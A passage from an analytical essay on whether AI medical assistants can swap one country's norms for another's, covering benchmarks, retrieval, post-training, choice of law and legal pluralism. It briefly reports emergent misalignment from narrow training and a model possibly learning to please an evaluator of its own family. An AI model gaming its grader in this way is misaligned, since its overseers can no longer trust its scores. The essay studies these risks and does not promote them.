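Building a test from local material doesn't guarantee that it uses local standards either. Shen and colleagues point to an earlier safety test, SafeBench, whose designers used real Chinese counselling conversations but took their categories of harm from American Psychological Association guidelines. A model with American defaults could do well on such a test while advising Chinese patients badly. Researchers have since tried to change models' defaults by training them on Chinese medical ethics and by naming a culture in prompts, but they first need a sound way to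 measure those defaults.

### Ignorance, preference or agreement

A model may give an answer that is wrong in France because it hasn't learned the French rule, or because it has learned the rule but follows another country's anyway. Supplying the French code could fix the first problem, but the second may require further training. A correct answer doesn't show that the model applied French law, because French and American law may agree.

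Direct questions can reveal that a model doesn't know a rule, but a model that knows a rule may still not follow it. In the Australian test, the medical model Med42 scored slightly higher than its base model, Llama 3 8B, on the multiple-choice questions (62% to 59%), but only 37% of its answers to the open questions passed, compared with 60% for the base model. Its weaker performance on the open questions therefore can't be explained simply by knowing less about ethics. These results don't show that Med42 preferred American rules, since an answer could also fail for claiming false credentials or giving unsafe advice.

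To show that a model favors another country's rules, researchers need cases where the two countries' rules differ. For example, when a patient threatens to kill someone, California may require the therapist to warn the intended victim, while France may punish the therapist for doing so. Researchers could ask a model for advice on this case three times, naming no country, then California, then France, and separately ask it to state the law in each place. If it can't state the French rule, ignorance probably explains any wrong advice about France. If it states the rule correctly but still tells the French therapist to warn the victim, something other than ignorance is causing the error.

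The models may not be following Californian law. The confidentiality results of Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that many models lean towards disclosure whenever a case sounds serious. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would also need cases where the American rule protects confidentiality more strongly. Texas would have been a good control, because its statute at the time of *Thapar* did not allow a therapist to warn the victim.

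Cases where countries agree are still worth including, but researchers should score them separately. The clause-swapping method of Anichkov and colleagues could help sort them. A judge would read the same answer twice, once with a Russian clause and once with its closest Polish or American counterpart, and lawyers would check the cases where the judge's verdict changed. Answers that satisfy both clauses don't show which country's norms the model follows.

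Shen and colleagues came closest to this design by asking the same questions with and without the country's name. But they did not separate out the questions on which Australian and American rules differ, so a model could score well by knowing only the rules the two countries share.

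## How would one country's corpus be swapped for another's, and does it work?

If a model gives American answers in other countries, its developer could swap the corpus of norms and keep the same model. This is cheaper than building a separate model for each country, which few companies could afford. Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit proposal in *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*. They trained a small model on Chinese norms and suggested that people elsewhere could adapt the method through "modular replacement of the underlying normative corpus". They ran experiments only in China, so they have not tried the replacement.

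### From local sources to a working system

A company moving an AI hospital assistant from California to Japan would first have to gather Japanese statutes, court decisions, professional codes and official guidance. For their Chinese system, Jin and colleagues collected 260 laws, industry standards and ethical guidelines covering 12 high-risk areas, including organ transplants, assisted reproduction and end-of-life care. The researchers and medical ethicists chose these areas because they often lead to lawsuits or public controversy.

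The company then has to rank the sources by authority. A statute outranks a ministry's guidance, but other rankings are less obvious. The Supreme Court of Japan's 2002 decision is the highest authority on whether to tell a patient he has cancer. But Japanese judges also look to medical practice at the time of treatment, so a recent hospital guideline may describe a doctor's present duty better than the judgment does. Only someone who knows Japanese law can decide which should rank higher. Jin and colleagues don't describe a method for ranking their sources.

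de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, explains why the ranking matters to software. The paper borrows the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen's picture of law as a set of layers, in which each norm gets its validity from one above it. A database that records these layers can warn that a court has struck down a regulation. Without them, a system can't distinguish a valid rule from one that merely appears often in its texts.

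Next, the company turns the documents into something a model can use. Jin and colleagues extracted 1,278 short rules, such as one that allows at most five women to receive sperm from the same donor. Short rules are easy to check, but they leave out the facts that make a real case hard. In *Case Repositories*, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed collecting cases instead. Researchers gather questions that people might ask an AI system in some field, and experts identify the features that matter. A language model varies those features to make new cases, and members of the public judge them. The judged cases can serve as precedents for the system.

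With a repository of this kind, the swap would take unusually little work, since the company could keep the cases and ask people in Japan for new judgments. That would fail if the original cases left out something that matters in Japan. For example, cases from California might never mention what the patient's family wants.

After inserting the norms, the company tests the system on cases that Japanese professionals have already answered, and updates the system as the law changes. Kolt and colleagues point out that the tests need updating too. Otherwise, a system that correctly follows an amended statute would lose marks.

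### Where the norms go in

A developer can insert a corpus at several points. Kolt and colleagues suggest comparing these points by robustness, speed, cost and access. The table gives a rough comparison. "Depth" means how much the norms shape answers when nothing in the conversation prompts the model to apply them.

| Insertion point | What the developer changes | Cost | Speed of an update | Depth |
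|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The general text from which the model first learns | Very high | Slow, often only with the next model | Deep, but the norms mix with everything else |
| Post-training | Later examples, ratings or a written constitution | Moderate to high | Days to months | Fairly deep, though older norms may survive |
| System prompt | Standing instructions at the start of each conversation | Low | Almost immediate | Shallow |
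| Retrieval | A database that software searches for each question | Low to edit, higher to build well | As soon as someone edits the database | Shallow, and dependent on finding the right text |

The ways to swap a corpus depend on who has access to the model. Only the developer can change its pre-training text, and a hospital that rents a commercial model can usually change little beyond the prompt and the database. Pre-training is also a poor place for a swap because a country's statutes and judgments make up a tiny share of the text, and the developer can't easily remove the old country's norms.

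Kolt and colleagues suggest combining a regularly updated legal knowledge base for each jurisdiction with instructions on how to choose between them. The software would search the right database while answering and add what it found to the prompt. This is the closest to a literal swap, since the Japanese and Californian databases would be separate files.

But the search can go wrong. According to de Martim, chatbots without retrieval tended to invent legal citations, while systems with retrieval more often cite real documents that are out of date, incomplete or without a clear legal basis. De Martim relies on earlier studies for this and did not run a new benchmark. He attributes the errors to the usual search method, which cuts documents into passages and returns those most similar to the question, even if they are not the law.

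De Martim gives an example from Article 150 of Brazil's constitution. Item VI(b) mentions religious bodies and temples, including their charitable organisations, but has no legal effect on its own. The rule that governments may not tax them is in the article's opening and the item above VI(b). Similarly, if a search returned only the clause of Article 1219 of China's Civil Code about explaining treatment to close relatives, a model might miss that the doctor must normally explain it to the patient.

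Laws also change, and an amending statute often gives only the new words, so software has to apply a chain of amendments to work out what a law required on a given date. It may also need both the date when a rule took effect and the date when the official database recorded it. A malpractice question usually depends on the standard at the time of treatment. In 1995, for example, the Supreme Court of Japan judged a doctor by the practice of 1983. A search for the most similar passage can't by itself identify which standard applied at the time.

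Moving a retrieval system to a new country therefore takes more than loading new files. Local experts also have to describe how the country's legal texts fit together and which events change them. De Martim designs mainly for legislation and constitutions, and leaves a full treatment of court decisions to later research. That is a bigger gap in England, where the *Montgomery* ruling changed doctors' duty to disclose risks without a change in statute.

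### National constitutions for models

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that national AI programmes write local norms into constitutions for post-training their own models, with Denmark as the example. Citizens would suggest and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them. Each constitution would have separate sections, partly so that other countries could reuse some of them. Each statement would cite its source, so a developer adapting the Danish text for Poland could see which statements rest on Danish statutes and need replacing.

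Beltoft and colleagues would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision has a main wording and at least one minority wording of equal standing, with a record of who supported each. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question open until someone uses the model, for instance when two countries' laws conflict. These labels would help when a country has no single answer to swap in. For example, a corpus with one rule per group would have hidden the split among Korean Americans in Blackhall and colleagues' survey.

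To test the drafting process, Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee over 100 rounds. They counted a run as successful if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. When developers held half the seats, at least 95% of runs succeeded as long as no more than 55% of the citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions. This result depends heavily on the assumption that every developer on the committee is honest.

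The review backlog matters more for keeping a corpus current. Even when all the citizens were honest, an average of 465 items were still waiting for review at the end, and only 77% of the harmless proposals had made it into the document. The researchers had limited the committee to 20 reviews per round, but a real committee would also have limited time. They did not train a model, and they assume that one can learn to follow such a document.

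### Can the norms come apart from the model?

Corpus swapping assumes that a developer can separate a system's norms from the rest of what it has learned. Retrieval keeps the texts separate from the model, but if Legrand is right about legal transplants, how the model interprets those texts still depends on its other training.

This assumption can be tested. A developer builds one system on country A's corpus, then replaces that corpus with country B's, and builds a second system on B's corpus from the start. If the norms are separable, the two systems should give similar answers, apart from the usual variation between training runs. Professionals from country B should mark both sets of answers, because the systems could agree and both be wrong. The developer could also put A's corpus back into the first system and check whether its original answers return.

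A made-up example shows why the choice of cases matters. Suppose a test has 200 cases, and the two countries' norms give the same answer in 150 of them. The swapped system gets 140 of those right, and 20 of the 50 on which the countries differ. Its overall accuracy is

(140 + 20) / 200 = 80%,

but where the countries differ it is only 20 / 50 = 40%. A system that had never seen B's corpus, and followed A's norms perfectly, would score 150 / 200 = 75%. The swap has therefore added five percentage points to a score that was already fairly high. If the countries agreed on 95% of the cases, the unswapped system would score 95% and look excellent.

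The wrong answers also need sorting by which country's norms they match. If most of the 30 errors on the disputed cases match A's norms, the model has kept the old norms despite the swap. If the errors fit neither country, the model has more likely misunderstood the new material. Fifty cases are too few for a precise result, since the 95% confidence interval around 40% runs from roughly 28% to 54%. More disputed cases would narrow it, but lawyers or doctors from both countries would have to write them.

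Separation can also fail in the other direction, when training on one subject changes a model's answers on another. Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that models they had trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. National norms differ from insecure code, but a developer who retrains a model on Japanese medical ethics should still check that its advice on other subjects hasn't changed.

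### Five rounds of training on Chinese medical ethics

Jin and colleagues report the most detailed results on using a national corpus in post-training. They used one model to turn each rule into questions from several people's points of view. Each question had to contain a breach of the rule without hinting that anything was wrong. For example, Chinese rules require sperm donors to be Chinese citizens by origin. One question describes a doctor who records a donor with only permanent residence as a "long-term resident" and doesn't check his nationality, because the couple likes his height and education.

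They then trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator model to give each answer six marks. Two are for risk: whether the answer contains false claims or breaches a norm, and whether it encourages unsafe or illegal conduct or fails to warn against it. The other four are for recognising the ethical problem, citing a law or guideline, giving practical advice and showing empathy. An answer with either risk scores −1. Any other answer scores the average of its four quality marks, which lies between 0 and 1.

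In each round, a very large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote several answers to each new question. The evaluator kept only the answers with perfect marks, and the researchers trained a much smaller DeepSeek model on them. They then generated more questions for the next round in the areas where the small model still did badly.

| Model | Risky answers | Average score on open questions | Correct answers on ethical knowledge |
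|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 16.2% | 0.229 | 26.8% |
| After round 1 | 4.9% | 0.886 | 36.7% |
| After round 3 | 4.5% | 0.924 | 41.2% |
| After round 5 | 3.2% | 0.936 | 43.1% |
| Small model with retrieval | not reported | not reported | 58.6% |
| Large DeepSeek model | 3.4% | 0.810 | 60.2% |

Most of the improvement on open questions came in the first round. By the fifth, the small model scored higher than the large one that had supplied its training answers, but the two gave risky answers about equally often. The small model's lead came from the quality marks, because its training answers had all cited a norm and shown empathy, and it learned to do both almost every time. Patients may well prefer such answers, but a model can cite a regulation and still apply it wrongly. The mark most relevant to whether a swap works, for following norms and getting facts right, stayed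 unstable throughout the five rounds.

The results were less encouraging on the knowledge questions, where the small model still got more than half wrong after five rounds of training. The version with retrieval did far better on them, and on questions about drug safety it scored 82.4%, compared with 52.8% after five rounds of training. Jin and colleagues do not explain how they built the retrieval version, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the idea that training changes how a model answers, while a database supplies rules that a small model hasn't memorised.

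The high scores warrant caution. A model from the same Qwen family as the evaluator marked the open answers in the final test, so the small model may partly have learned to give answers that this family of models scores highly. The evaluator agreed with human markers at least 97% of the time on each of the six marks, but that test covered only 216 answers. The paper's main text calls those markers experts in medicine and bioethics, while its ethics statement describes them as six undergraduates aged 18 to 20 with training in both subjects.

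Moving this pipeline to Japan would take more than replacing the 260 documents. The evaluator learned from 424 answers marked by Chinese students, so Japanese markers would have to mark a new set. The question templates came from the queries of people using medical AI in China. DeepSeek's large model wrote the training answers, which therefore also reflect whatever norms it already had. The Chinese test is itself partly based on foreign guidance, because its emergency questions rely on a handbook from the British Manchester Triage Group.

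The pipeline would still be a good place to run the swap test. A researcher could give one copy of the small model the Chinese training and then a Japanese version of it, give another copy only the Japanese version, and compare the two. Assisted reproduction would supply useful cases. For example, China forbids medical staff to carry out surrogacy in any form, while California allows it. Assisted reproduction was also one of the two areas, along with organ transplants, in which every model in the Chinese study struggled.

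### Naming the country in a prompt

The easiest thing a developer can do is name a country in the prompt. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) asked several OpenAI models ten questions from international values surveys, on topics such as trust in other people and the importance of God. When the prompt named no country, the answers most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country, for each of 107 countries and territories. With GPT-4 and its immediate successors, this brought the answers closer to the local survey results in 71% to 81% of those places.

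Developers have since replaced those models, and later work has questioned the method. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that such results changed with the format of the questions. A model that matched a culture on some issues did not reliably match it on others, and naming a culture in the prompt had erratic effects.

Even a reliable result of this kind would reveal little about professional norms. A doctor can't learn what Japanese law requires of her from the average Japanese person's view on abortion. Naming a country also gives the model no new rules, so the model can only use what it learned in training. In Shen and colleagues' test, naming Australia barely changed the models' multiple-choice scores. A developer should therefore compare any real swap with cultural prompting, because a database of Japanese law adds little if it does no better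 than the words "answer for Japan".

### Unwritten practice

Some norms never appear in a corpus because nobody writes them down. In many Chinese hospitals, for example, doctors usually speak to the family before the patient. A newly qualified doctor learns this by watching colleagues and noticing what gets her into trouble.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether language models can learn norms this way. They added a small model to a group of two other models discussing difficult exam questions. The group had a secret rule, and the other two answered "No response." whenever the newcomer broke it. The researchers used 48 arbitrary rules, such as including a smiley face or writing "plok" instead of "therefore", so that the models couldn't already know them.

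A newcomer that could look back only at its last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, which works out the rule and edits the newcomer's message before the group sees it. In principle, a developer could replace such a module without changing the rest of the system, much as one country's corpus would be swapped for another's.

The researchers tried four designs for the module. The simplest edited the message to resemble the group's messages, without stating a rule, and it complied about 61% of the time. Another wrote down the rule and then applied it, which worked 63% of the time on Google's Gemma 4 31B but only 6% of the time on the smaller Qwen3 8B. A module's success may therefore depend heavily on the model it runs on.

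Equivalent rules also produced very different results. With the simplest design, Qwen3 8B began messages with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it. When an otherwise identical rule required "zorbax", its messages began with that word less than 2% of the time. If models handled norms separately from everything else they had learned, this gap should not exist. Wynn and colleagues suggest the gap may come from how models split words into pieces, or from the examples each module happened to see.

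In a further experiment, the modules failed to separate the group's real rule from individual members' habits that nobody enforced, such as always using a certain symbol. They copied both, and their written descriptions presented both as compulsory. The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave the members wasteful habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Copying these left little room for the answer. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and compliance with the real rule fell by more than half.

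A hospital assistant with this fault might notice that doctors speak to the family first and that one surgeon always draws diagrams, and treat both as rules. The experiments are weaker evidence about corpus swapping in general, because the modules had to guess the norms from behaviour, while a system with a Japanese statute in its database can read the norm directly. But for norms that exist only in practice, the developer will probably need local professionals to write them down and identify which ones colleagues enforce.

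### Missing sources and missing categories

Jin and colleagues needed 260 documents for 12 areas of medicine, and many countries will have fewer. Ethics committees may not publish their advice, and older judgments may exist only on paper. A developer short of local cases might translate foreign ones or use a model to invent some, but both would bring foreign norms back into the corpus. Feng and colleagues' method offers some protection, because local people judge the invented cases before the system uses them. If there is still no good source, the assistant should tell the user that it has found no local authority rather than answer confidently from another country's corpus.

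Translation can also hide differences, as when the Japanese term *anraku-shi* is translated as "euthanasia", which matches it only loosely. The format in which a system stores its rules can hide differences too. Suppose an American developer files every medical rule under the doctor's duty, the patient's consent or an exception. The Chinese clause on relatives would be filed as an exception, even though it changes who makes the decision in the cases it covers. Swapping the corpus would leave these categories in place, because they belong to the general system. The developer would have to let local experts change the categories as well as fill them in.

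### Old law and leftover norms

Updating a model through further training, unlike editing a database, can make it worse at what it already does well. In the fourth and fifth rounds of the Chinese study, the small model got slightly worse in some areas where it had been strong. Jin and colleagues suspect this was because those areas had received no new training examples. A developer who retrains a model after a change in transplant law may therefore also have to repeat its training on confidentiality.

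Slow updates may also affect the people who rely on a system. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people with personal assistants in a world where the most useful values keep changing. Each assistant keeps a model of its user's values, *M*, and adjusts it towards the user's current values, *V*, at each step:

*M*(*t* + 1) = (1 − λ)*M*(*t*) + λ*V*(*t*)

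The number λ sets how fast the assistant learns. If a person's values change at a steady rate, then under this rule the assistant stays 1/λ steps behind, which is ten steps when λ is 0.1. The assistant also influences its user, pulling *V* back towards the outdated *M*. In the simulations, a strong and unchanging pull kept people from adapting to new conditions.

An old corpus could plausibly have a similar effect, although the simulated assistants learn one person's values rather than a country's law, and the simulation involves no language models. In Japan, for example, telling cancer patients their diagnosis went from rare to normal within about two decades. An assistant with a corpus from 2000 would have kept advising doctors that withholding the diagnosis was normal, and doctors who trusted it might have changed their practice more slowly.

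A model may also keep norms from its earlier training even after the developer has supplied a correct and current corpus. These norms could come from its pre-training text, the developer's safety training or, as in the Chinese study, another model's answers. The American references in the Australian test may have come from one of these sources. Further training on cases where the old and new countries differ might weaken these norms, and would do more than training on cases where the countries agree.

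Developers can look for leftover norms by removing the new corpus and asking the same questions. Suppose an assistant answers correctly with a Japanese database but gives Californian answers without it. Its correct answers then depend on the search finding the right passage. When the search fails, a doctor in Osaka will get Californian advice and won't be able to tell from the answer.

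## Which country's norms apply when a case crosses borders or a country is divided?

A developer with complete corpora of Polish and German norms still needs a rule for choosing between them. Judges face the same problem whenever a dispute involves more than one country, and they use choice-of-law rules to resolve it.

### One consultation in several countries

A woman in Warsaw has a video appointment with an oncologist in Munich. He uses an AI assistant to plan what to tell her about a scan that shows incurable cancer. A company in San Francisco developed the assistant, which runs on a server in Dublin. It matters which country's norms apply because Polish law gives doctors more room than German law to withhold a poor prognosis.

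The places on Kolt and colleagues' list of options lead to four countries in this case.

| Place whose law might apply | Country in this case | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the system operates | Germany or Poland | The doctor uses it in one country and the patient hears the advice in another |
| Where its servers are | Ireland | The cloud company can move the work abroad overnight |
| Where the developer is | United States | One country's law would follow the product everywhere |
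| Where the deployer is | Germany | A clinic could pick its base for the lenient rules |
| Where the user is | Germany | It would be Poland if the patient typed the question herself |
| Where the affected people are | Poland | There may be several, in different countries |

The server's location is the weakest basis for choosing which norms apply. The doctor and patient probably don't know where it is, and the patient's rights would change if the cloud company moved the work to another country. Using the developer's location would bring back the American norms that the swap was supposed to remove. There are better reasons to use the norms of the doctor's country or the patient's. The doctor trained under German rules and can't learn the law of every place his patients call from. The patient bears the consequences of the advice, and Polish institutions are accountable to her.

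Kolt and colleagues leave open who should choose which country's norms apply. Developers and users have an interest in the outcome. Legislators can fix a rule in advance, but only for their own country. Courts hear both sides, but they do so months or years after the assistant has given its advice. The assistant needs an answer within seconds and has to rely on facts typed in by one person.

### How courts choose

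A court starts from connecting factors, facts that link a case to a place, such as where an injury happened or where a person lives. Under Rome II, the EU regulation on liability outside contracts, a court by default applies the law of the country where the damage occurs. If both parties live in the same country, its law applies instead, and a judge can depart from either rule when the case is clearly much more closely connected with another country. If the oncologist prescribed a drug that injured the woman in Warsaw, a judge would begin with Polish law.

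The parties can often choose the governing law themselves. Rome I, the companion regulation on contracts, lets them name it in their agreement, but a business that markets to consumers abroad can't use such a clause to take away protections those consumers have at home. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could consult agreements of this kind. But an AI company's terms of service would be a poor guide, because a clause choosing Californian law for disputes between the company and its users has no bearing on what a doctor in Munich owes a patient who never saw the terms.

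Some American courts still apply the law of the place of injury almost automatically, while others ask which state has the greater interest in the issue. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), a woman from New York was hurt in Ontario while riding in a car driven by a friend, also from New York. Ontario's law at the time barred passengers from suing the driver, so a court that looked only to the place of the accident would have dismissed her claim. New York's highest court applied New York law because both people lived there and had begun their trip there.

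Under the public-policy exception, a court can refuse to apply foreign law that its own rules would otherwise require it to apply, if doing so would violate fundamental values of its legal system. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it seized ten of Kuwait Airways' aircraft and issued a decree transferring the airline's property to Iraqi Airways. Iraqi Airways relied on that decree when Kuwait Airways sued it in London. In 2002 the House of Lords refused to recognise the decree because it was part of a flagrant breach of international law. The exception is narrow. Benjamin Cardozo, a New York judge, explained in 1918 that a foreign law is not objectionable just because it differs from the court's own.

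An AI system could copy this exception only if someone had first decided whose fundamental values it should protect. A London court protects those of English law, but an assistant sold in 50 countries has no single legal system to rely on, so its developer would have to choose the values, perhaps from human rights law.

### The patient's location or the doctor's?

In the United States, a doctor who treats someone by video usually needs a licence from the patient's state. The Vermont Department of Health (2023) says that medicine takes place where the patient is at the time of the call. The American Medical Association's *Many state medical boards looking to update telemedicine policy* describes this as the prevailing licensing standard in state medical practice acts. However, the association's *Medical boards get guidance on setting rules for telemedicine* reports that a 2022 policy from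 the Federation of State Medical Boards allows some care across state lines without that licence.

The European Union's *Directive 2011/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) adopts the opposite rule for patients who use healthcare in another member state. Care normally counts as taking place where the patient receives it, but Article 3(d) treats telemedicine as taking place in the member state where the provider is established. Article 4 then applies that state's legislation and its quality and safety standards. The woman in Warsaw would therefore be treated under German rules, whereas an American-style rule would apply Polish ones.

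Australia is closer to the American position. The law firm Hall & Wilcox, in *Cross-border healthcare provided via telemedicine*, notes that Australian privacy and consumer law applies to overseas companies that provide telehealth to people in Australia.

Neither the American standard nor the directive fully settles which law governs a malpractice claim. The American standard covers licensing. A court chooses the law for a damages claim separately, though it will often start from the place of injury and so apply the law of the patient's state anyway. The directive expressly leaves in force Rome I and Rome II, the EU's choice-of-law regulations. The oncologist could therefore have to meet German professional standards during the call and still face a claim under Polish law if his advice injured the patient. An assistant with a single "country" setting could not represent this, because it would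 need one corpus for the doctor's conduct and possibly another for his liability.

In *UJ v Österreichische Zahnärztekammer* (2025), a dentist in Austria examined patients and took scans for a German clinic, which planned their treatment with dental aligners and monitored it through an app. The EU's Court of Justice held that telemedicine covers only care supplied "exclusively via information and communication technologies" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons), so the remote part of the treatment did not make all of it telemedicine. German rules applied to the clinic's remote work and Austrian rules to what the dentist did in person. An AI system that assisted with the whole treatment would have to switch from one country's norms to the other's partway through.

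None of these rules fits well when a patient consults a chatbot without a doctor, because legislators wrote them with human providers in mind. The directive defines healthcare as services that health professionals provide to patients, and medical boards license people. Developers can still borrow the connecting factors by analogy.

### Choosing the rule that chooses

Choice-of-law rules also differ between countries, because they are part of each country's own law. If the woman from Warsaw calls the same doctor while on holiday in Vermont, Vermont's medical board will regard this as medicine practised in Vermont, but under the directive's test it is still practised in Germany. An assistant that has both corpora can't settle the matter by consulting them, because their rules conflict over which place's law applies.

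Each country's rules can determine which country's law applies to a case, but the system must first decide which country's rules to use. Any further rule for making that choice would also come from somewhere, so the problem would repeat. Corpus swapping doesn't solve this, because it can supply a country's norms only after someone has selected that country.

Two countries' rules can each refer a case to the other's law, a problem that lawyers call renvoi. In a case that reached France's highest court in 1878, a Bavarian named Forgo had died after living in France since childhood. French choice-of-law rules applied Bavarian law to his estate, but the Bavarian rules applied the law of the place where he lived, which was France. The court applied French law, which gave the estate to the French state rather than to his mother's relatives, who would have inherited under Bavarian law.

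Courts avoid an endless regress over whose rules choose the law because each court belongs to a state and starts with that state's choice-of-law rules. Someone has to give an AI system a comparable starting point. A hospital can do this fairly easily for a system its own staff use, since it already operates under one country's law, but the developer of a general assistant has no obvious starting point to choose.

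The assistant won't always have to choose, however. If Polish and German norms both require the doctor to answer the woman's direct question truthfully, the assistant can advise him to do so without deciding which applies. American lawyers call this a false conflict. When the norms differ, the assistant can often give both answers and the fact that determines which one applies. That works for advice, but less well when the assistant has to act, for example by sending a medical record to a relative.

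### Could a treaty settle it?

Some countries have agreed on common rules for deciding which country's law governs a case. The EU's Rome I and Rome II regulations apply in every member state except Denmark, so judges in Warsaw and Munich should select the same law for most claims. A similar agreement for AI systems would give developers a starting point that no single country had imposed.

Even the European regulations leave gaps. Rome II excludes defamation and violations of privacy, so national choice-of-law rules may apply to a claim over leaked medical records. It also lets each country's courts reject a result of the common rules on public-policy grounds. Agreement has been harder to reach worldwide. A 1973 Hague convention sets out which law governs liability for defective products, an obvious model for AI, but only about a dozen countries have joined, all in Europe.

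A treaty would also be addressed to courts and governments, so developers would follow it only if national law required them to or they chose to. Countries that didn't join would keep their own rules, and the treaty could end the regress only among those that did. Its authority would come from its members' consent, and a developer would have to add it to the general system as a rule above all the local corpora.

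### Several laws in one country

Knowing the correct location may not be enough to identify the right norms, because the same territory can have more than one body of law. This is called legal pluralism, and India's personal laws are a major example. Indian criminal law applies to people of all religions, but the law on marriage, divorce and inheritance often depends on a person's religion.

Inheritance shares in India can depend on the family's religion, so an assistant can't always work them out from the user's country alone. A woman in Mumbai might ask how much she will inherit from her widowed father, who died without a will and left one daughter and one son. If the family is Hindu, Buddhist, Jain or Sikh, the same statute applies, and she and her brother each take half. They also take half each if the family is Christian. If the family is Muslim, she generally takes one third and her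 brother two thirds.

Her father's religion may not settle it either. A Muslim who marries under India's secular marriage statute, the Special Marriage Act of 1954, generally comes under a secular inheritance law. In 2023 a Muslim couple in Kerala, C. Shukkur and Sheena, married each other again under this Act so that their three daughters would inherit everything. Under Muslim law, part of Shukkur's property would have gone to his brothers. The assistant would therefore have to ask the woman in Mumbai how her parents married as well as what religion they belonged to, because guessing from her surname would be unreliable and offensive.

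### Four groups in Los Angeles

In India, the law assigns people to groups. People living under the same law can also disagree about medical norms, as Blackhall and colleagues found in Los Angeles. They surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior citizen centres, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers from the respondent's own ethnic group asked about a patient with incurable cancer that had spread. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement.

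| | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that he will probably die | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| The patient should mainly decide about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

At least 90% of each group thought the doctor should tell the family, but the groups disagreed about whether the doctor should also tell the patient. 57% of Korean Americans and 45% of Mexican Americans thought the family should be the main decision-maker about life support.

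Ethnicity was the factor most strongly related to people's answers, but a developer who used it to select the norms would achieve little. A rule of always telling the patient the diagnosis would go against the views of about 226 of the 800 people. A rule that followed the majority in each group would withhold the diagnosis only from Korean Americans, and would still go against the views of about 214 people. Following each group's majority would help more with the question of whether to tell the patient that he will probably die, but it would only reduce the number from about 370 to 302, which is still more than a third of the sample.

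Views also differed within the groups. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers wanted the doctor to tell the patient the diagnosis, compared with 60% of the rest. Among European Americans, 52% of Jewish respondents wanted the doctor to tell the patient that he would probably die, compared with 75% of the others.

These figures come from volunteers at senior centres more than 30 years ago and may not hold for younger people or other cities. The Los Angeles respondents answered questions about a hypothetical patient, and some may have wanted something different for themselves. In later interviews with 26 older Korean Americans in New York, 23 agreed that doctors should tell patients they have cancer. The sample is tiny, but the result is another reason not to treat "Korean American" as a fixed set of norms.

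### Ask the patient, or apply one rule?

Blackhall and colleagues concluded, as Freedman had, that doctors should ask patients how much they want to know and who should decide. Santa Clara University's *Minority patients need culture brokers* recommends a similar approach for Latino patients. Asking lets a patient involve her family without anyone assuming that she wants to. It also avoids a danger that Asai (1995) raised in *Should physicians tell patients the truth?*, that replacing silence with compulsory disclosure may seriously harm the minority of patients who don't want to know.

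Asking patients about their preferences has to happen early and in private. Asking after a bad scan suggests bad news, so a doctor would do better to ask before the test. Relatives may also answer for the patient. The review *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* describes a young Latina immigrant with terminal cancer whose male relatives dominated decisions, which limited how much doctors communicated with her. An assistant on a shared phone could easily record the relatives' preferences as hers.

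A patient can give up a protection that exists only for her benefit, but many norms protect other people. A man who threatens to kill someone can't choose a jurisdiction where therapists have no duty to warn the victim, and a brother can't choose the inheritance law that gives him twice his sister's share. The case for a common public rule is strong for such norms because everyone can know the rule in advance, voters can change it, and nobody has to declare a religion or ethnic group to find out what it requires. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that AI systems that pick which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law.

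A common rule can also be unfair, especially if the majority bases it on its own customs. India's constitution makes a uniform civil code a goal for the government, and the state of Uttarakhand brought one into force in 2025. Supporters argue that the code protects women from unequal religious rules. Many Muslim critics regard it as an intrusion on their religion and point out that it exempts tribal communities.

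The two approaches can be combined fairly easily for medical information. A public rule can require every doctor to ask each patient how much she wants to know. Doctors then tell patients different amounts under the same rule, without having to infer their wishes from their ethnicity. This doesn't work for inheritance, where one person's choice reduces another's share, so a legislature has to decide how much choice to allow.

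### False locations

If a system's answers depend on location, some users will lie about where they are. A clinic manager in Shanghai who wants help arranging a surrogacy, which China forbids medical staff to carry out, could tell the assistant that the clinic is in California. Kolt and colleagues suggest checking location with real-time geolocation and information about the user or deployer. But a virtual private network can make a computer in Shanghai appear to be in Los Angeles, and an honest user may be travelling or asking on behalf of a relative abroad. Other users, such as a woman whose violent husband is looking for her, have good reasons to hide their location.

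Providers can exploit location rules as well. When the rules of the provider's country apply, as with telemedicine in the EU, a company can set up in the member state with the most lenient rules and treat patients in the others. A rule based on the patient's location removes that incentive but gives patients a reason to lie about where they are.

How much a user's false claim matters depends on the request. Anyone can read California's surrogacy law, so an assistant can explain it to a user in Shanghai without checking anything. But a developer could reasonably require better evidence than the user's word before the assistant drafts the clinic's documents or books the procedure. A hospital that deploys the assistant can supply that evidence, since it knows where its doctors are licensed and usually where its patients live.

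Kolt and colleagues call for tests of whether AI systems identify the right jurisdiction. One test would keep the medical question the same and move the patient, the doctor and the server to another country, one at a time. Lawyers would decide beforehand which moves should change the answer. A system that gave different advice when only the server moved would fail, even if it stated both countries' law correctly.

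## Which norms should stay fixed whatever the local corpus says?

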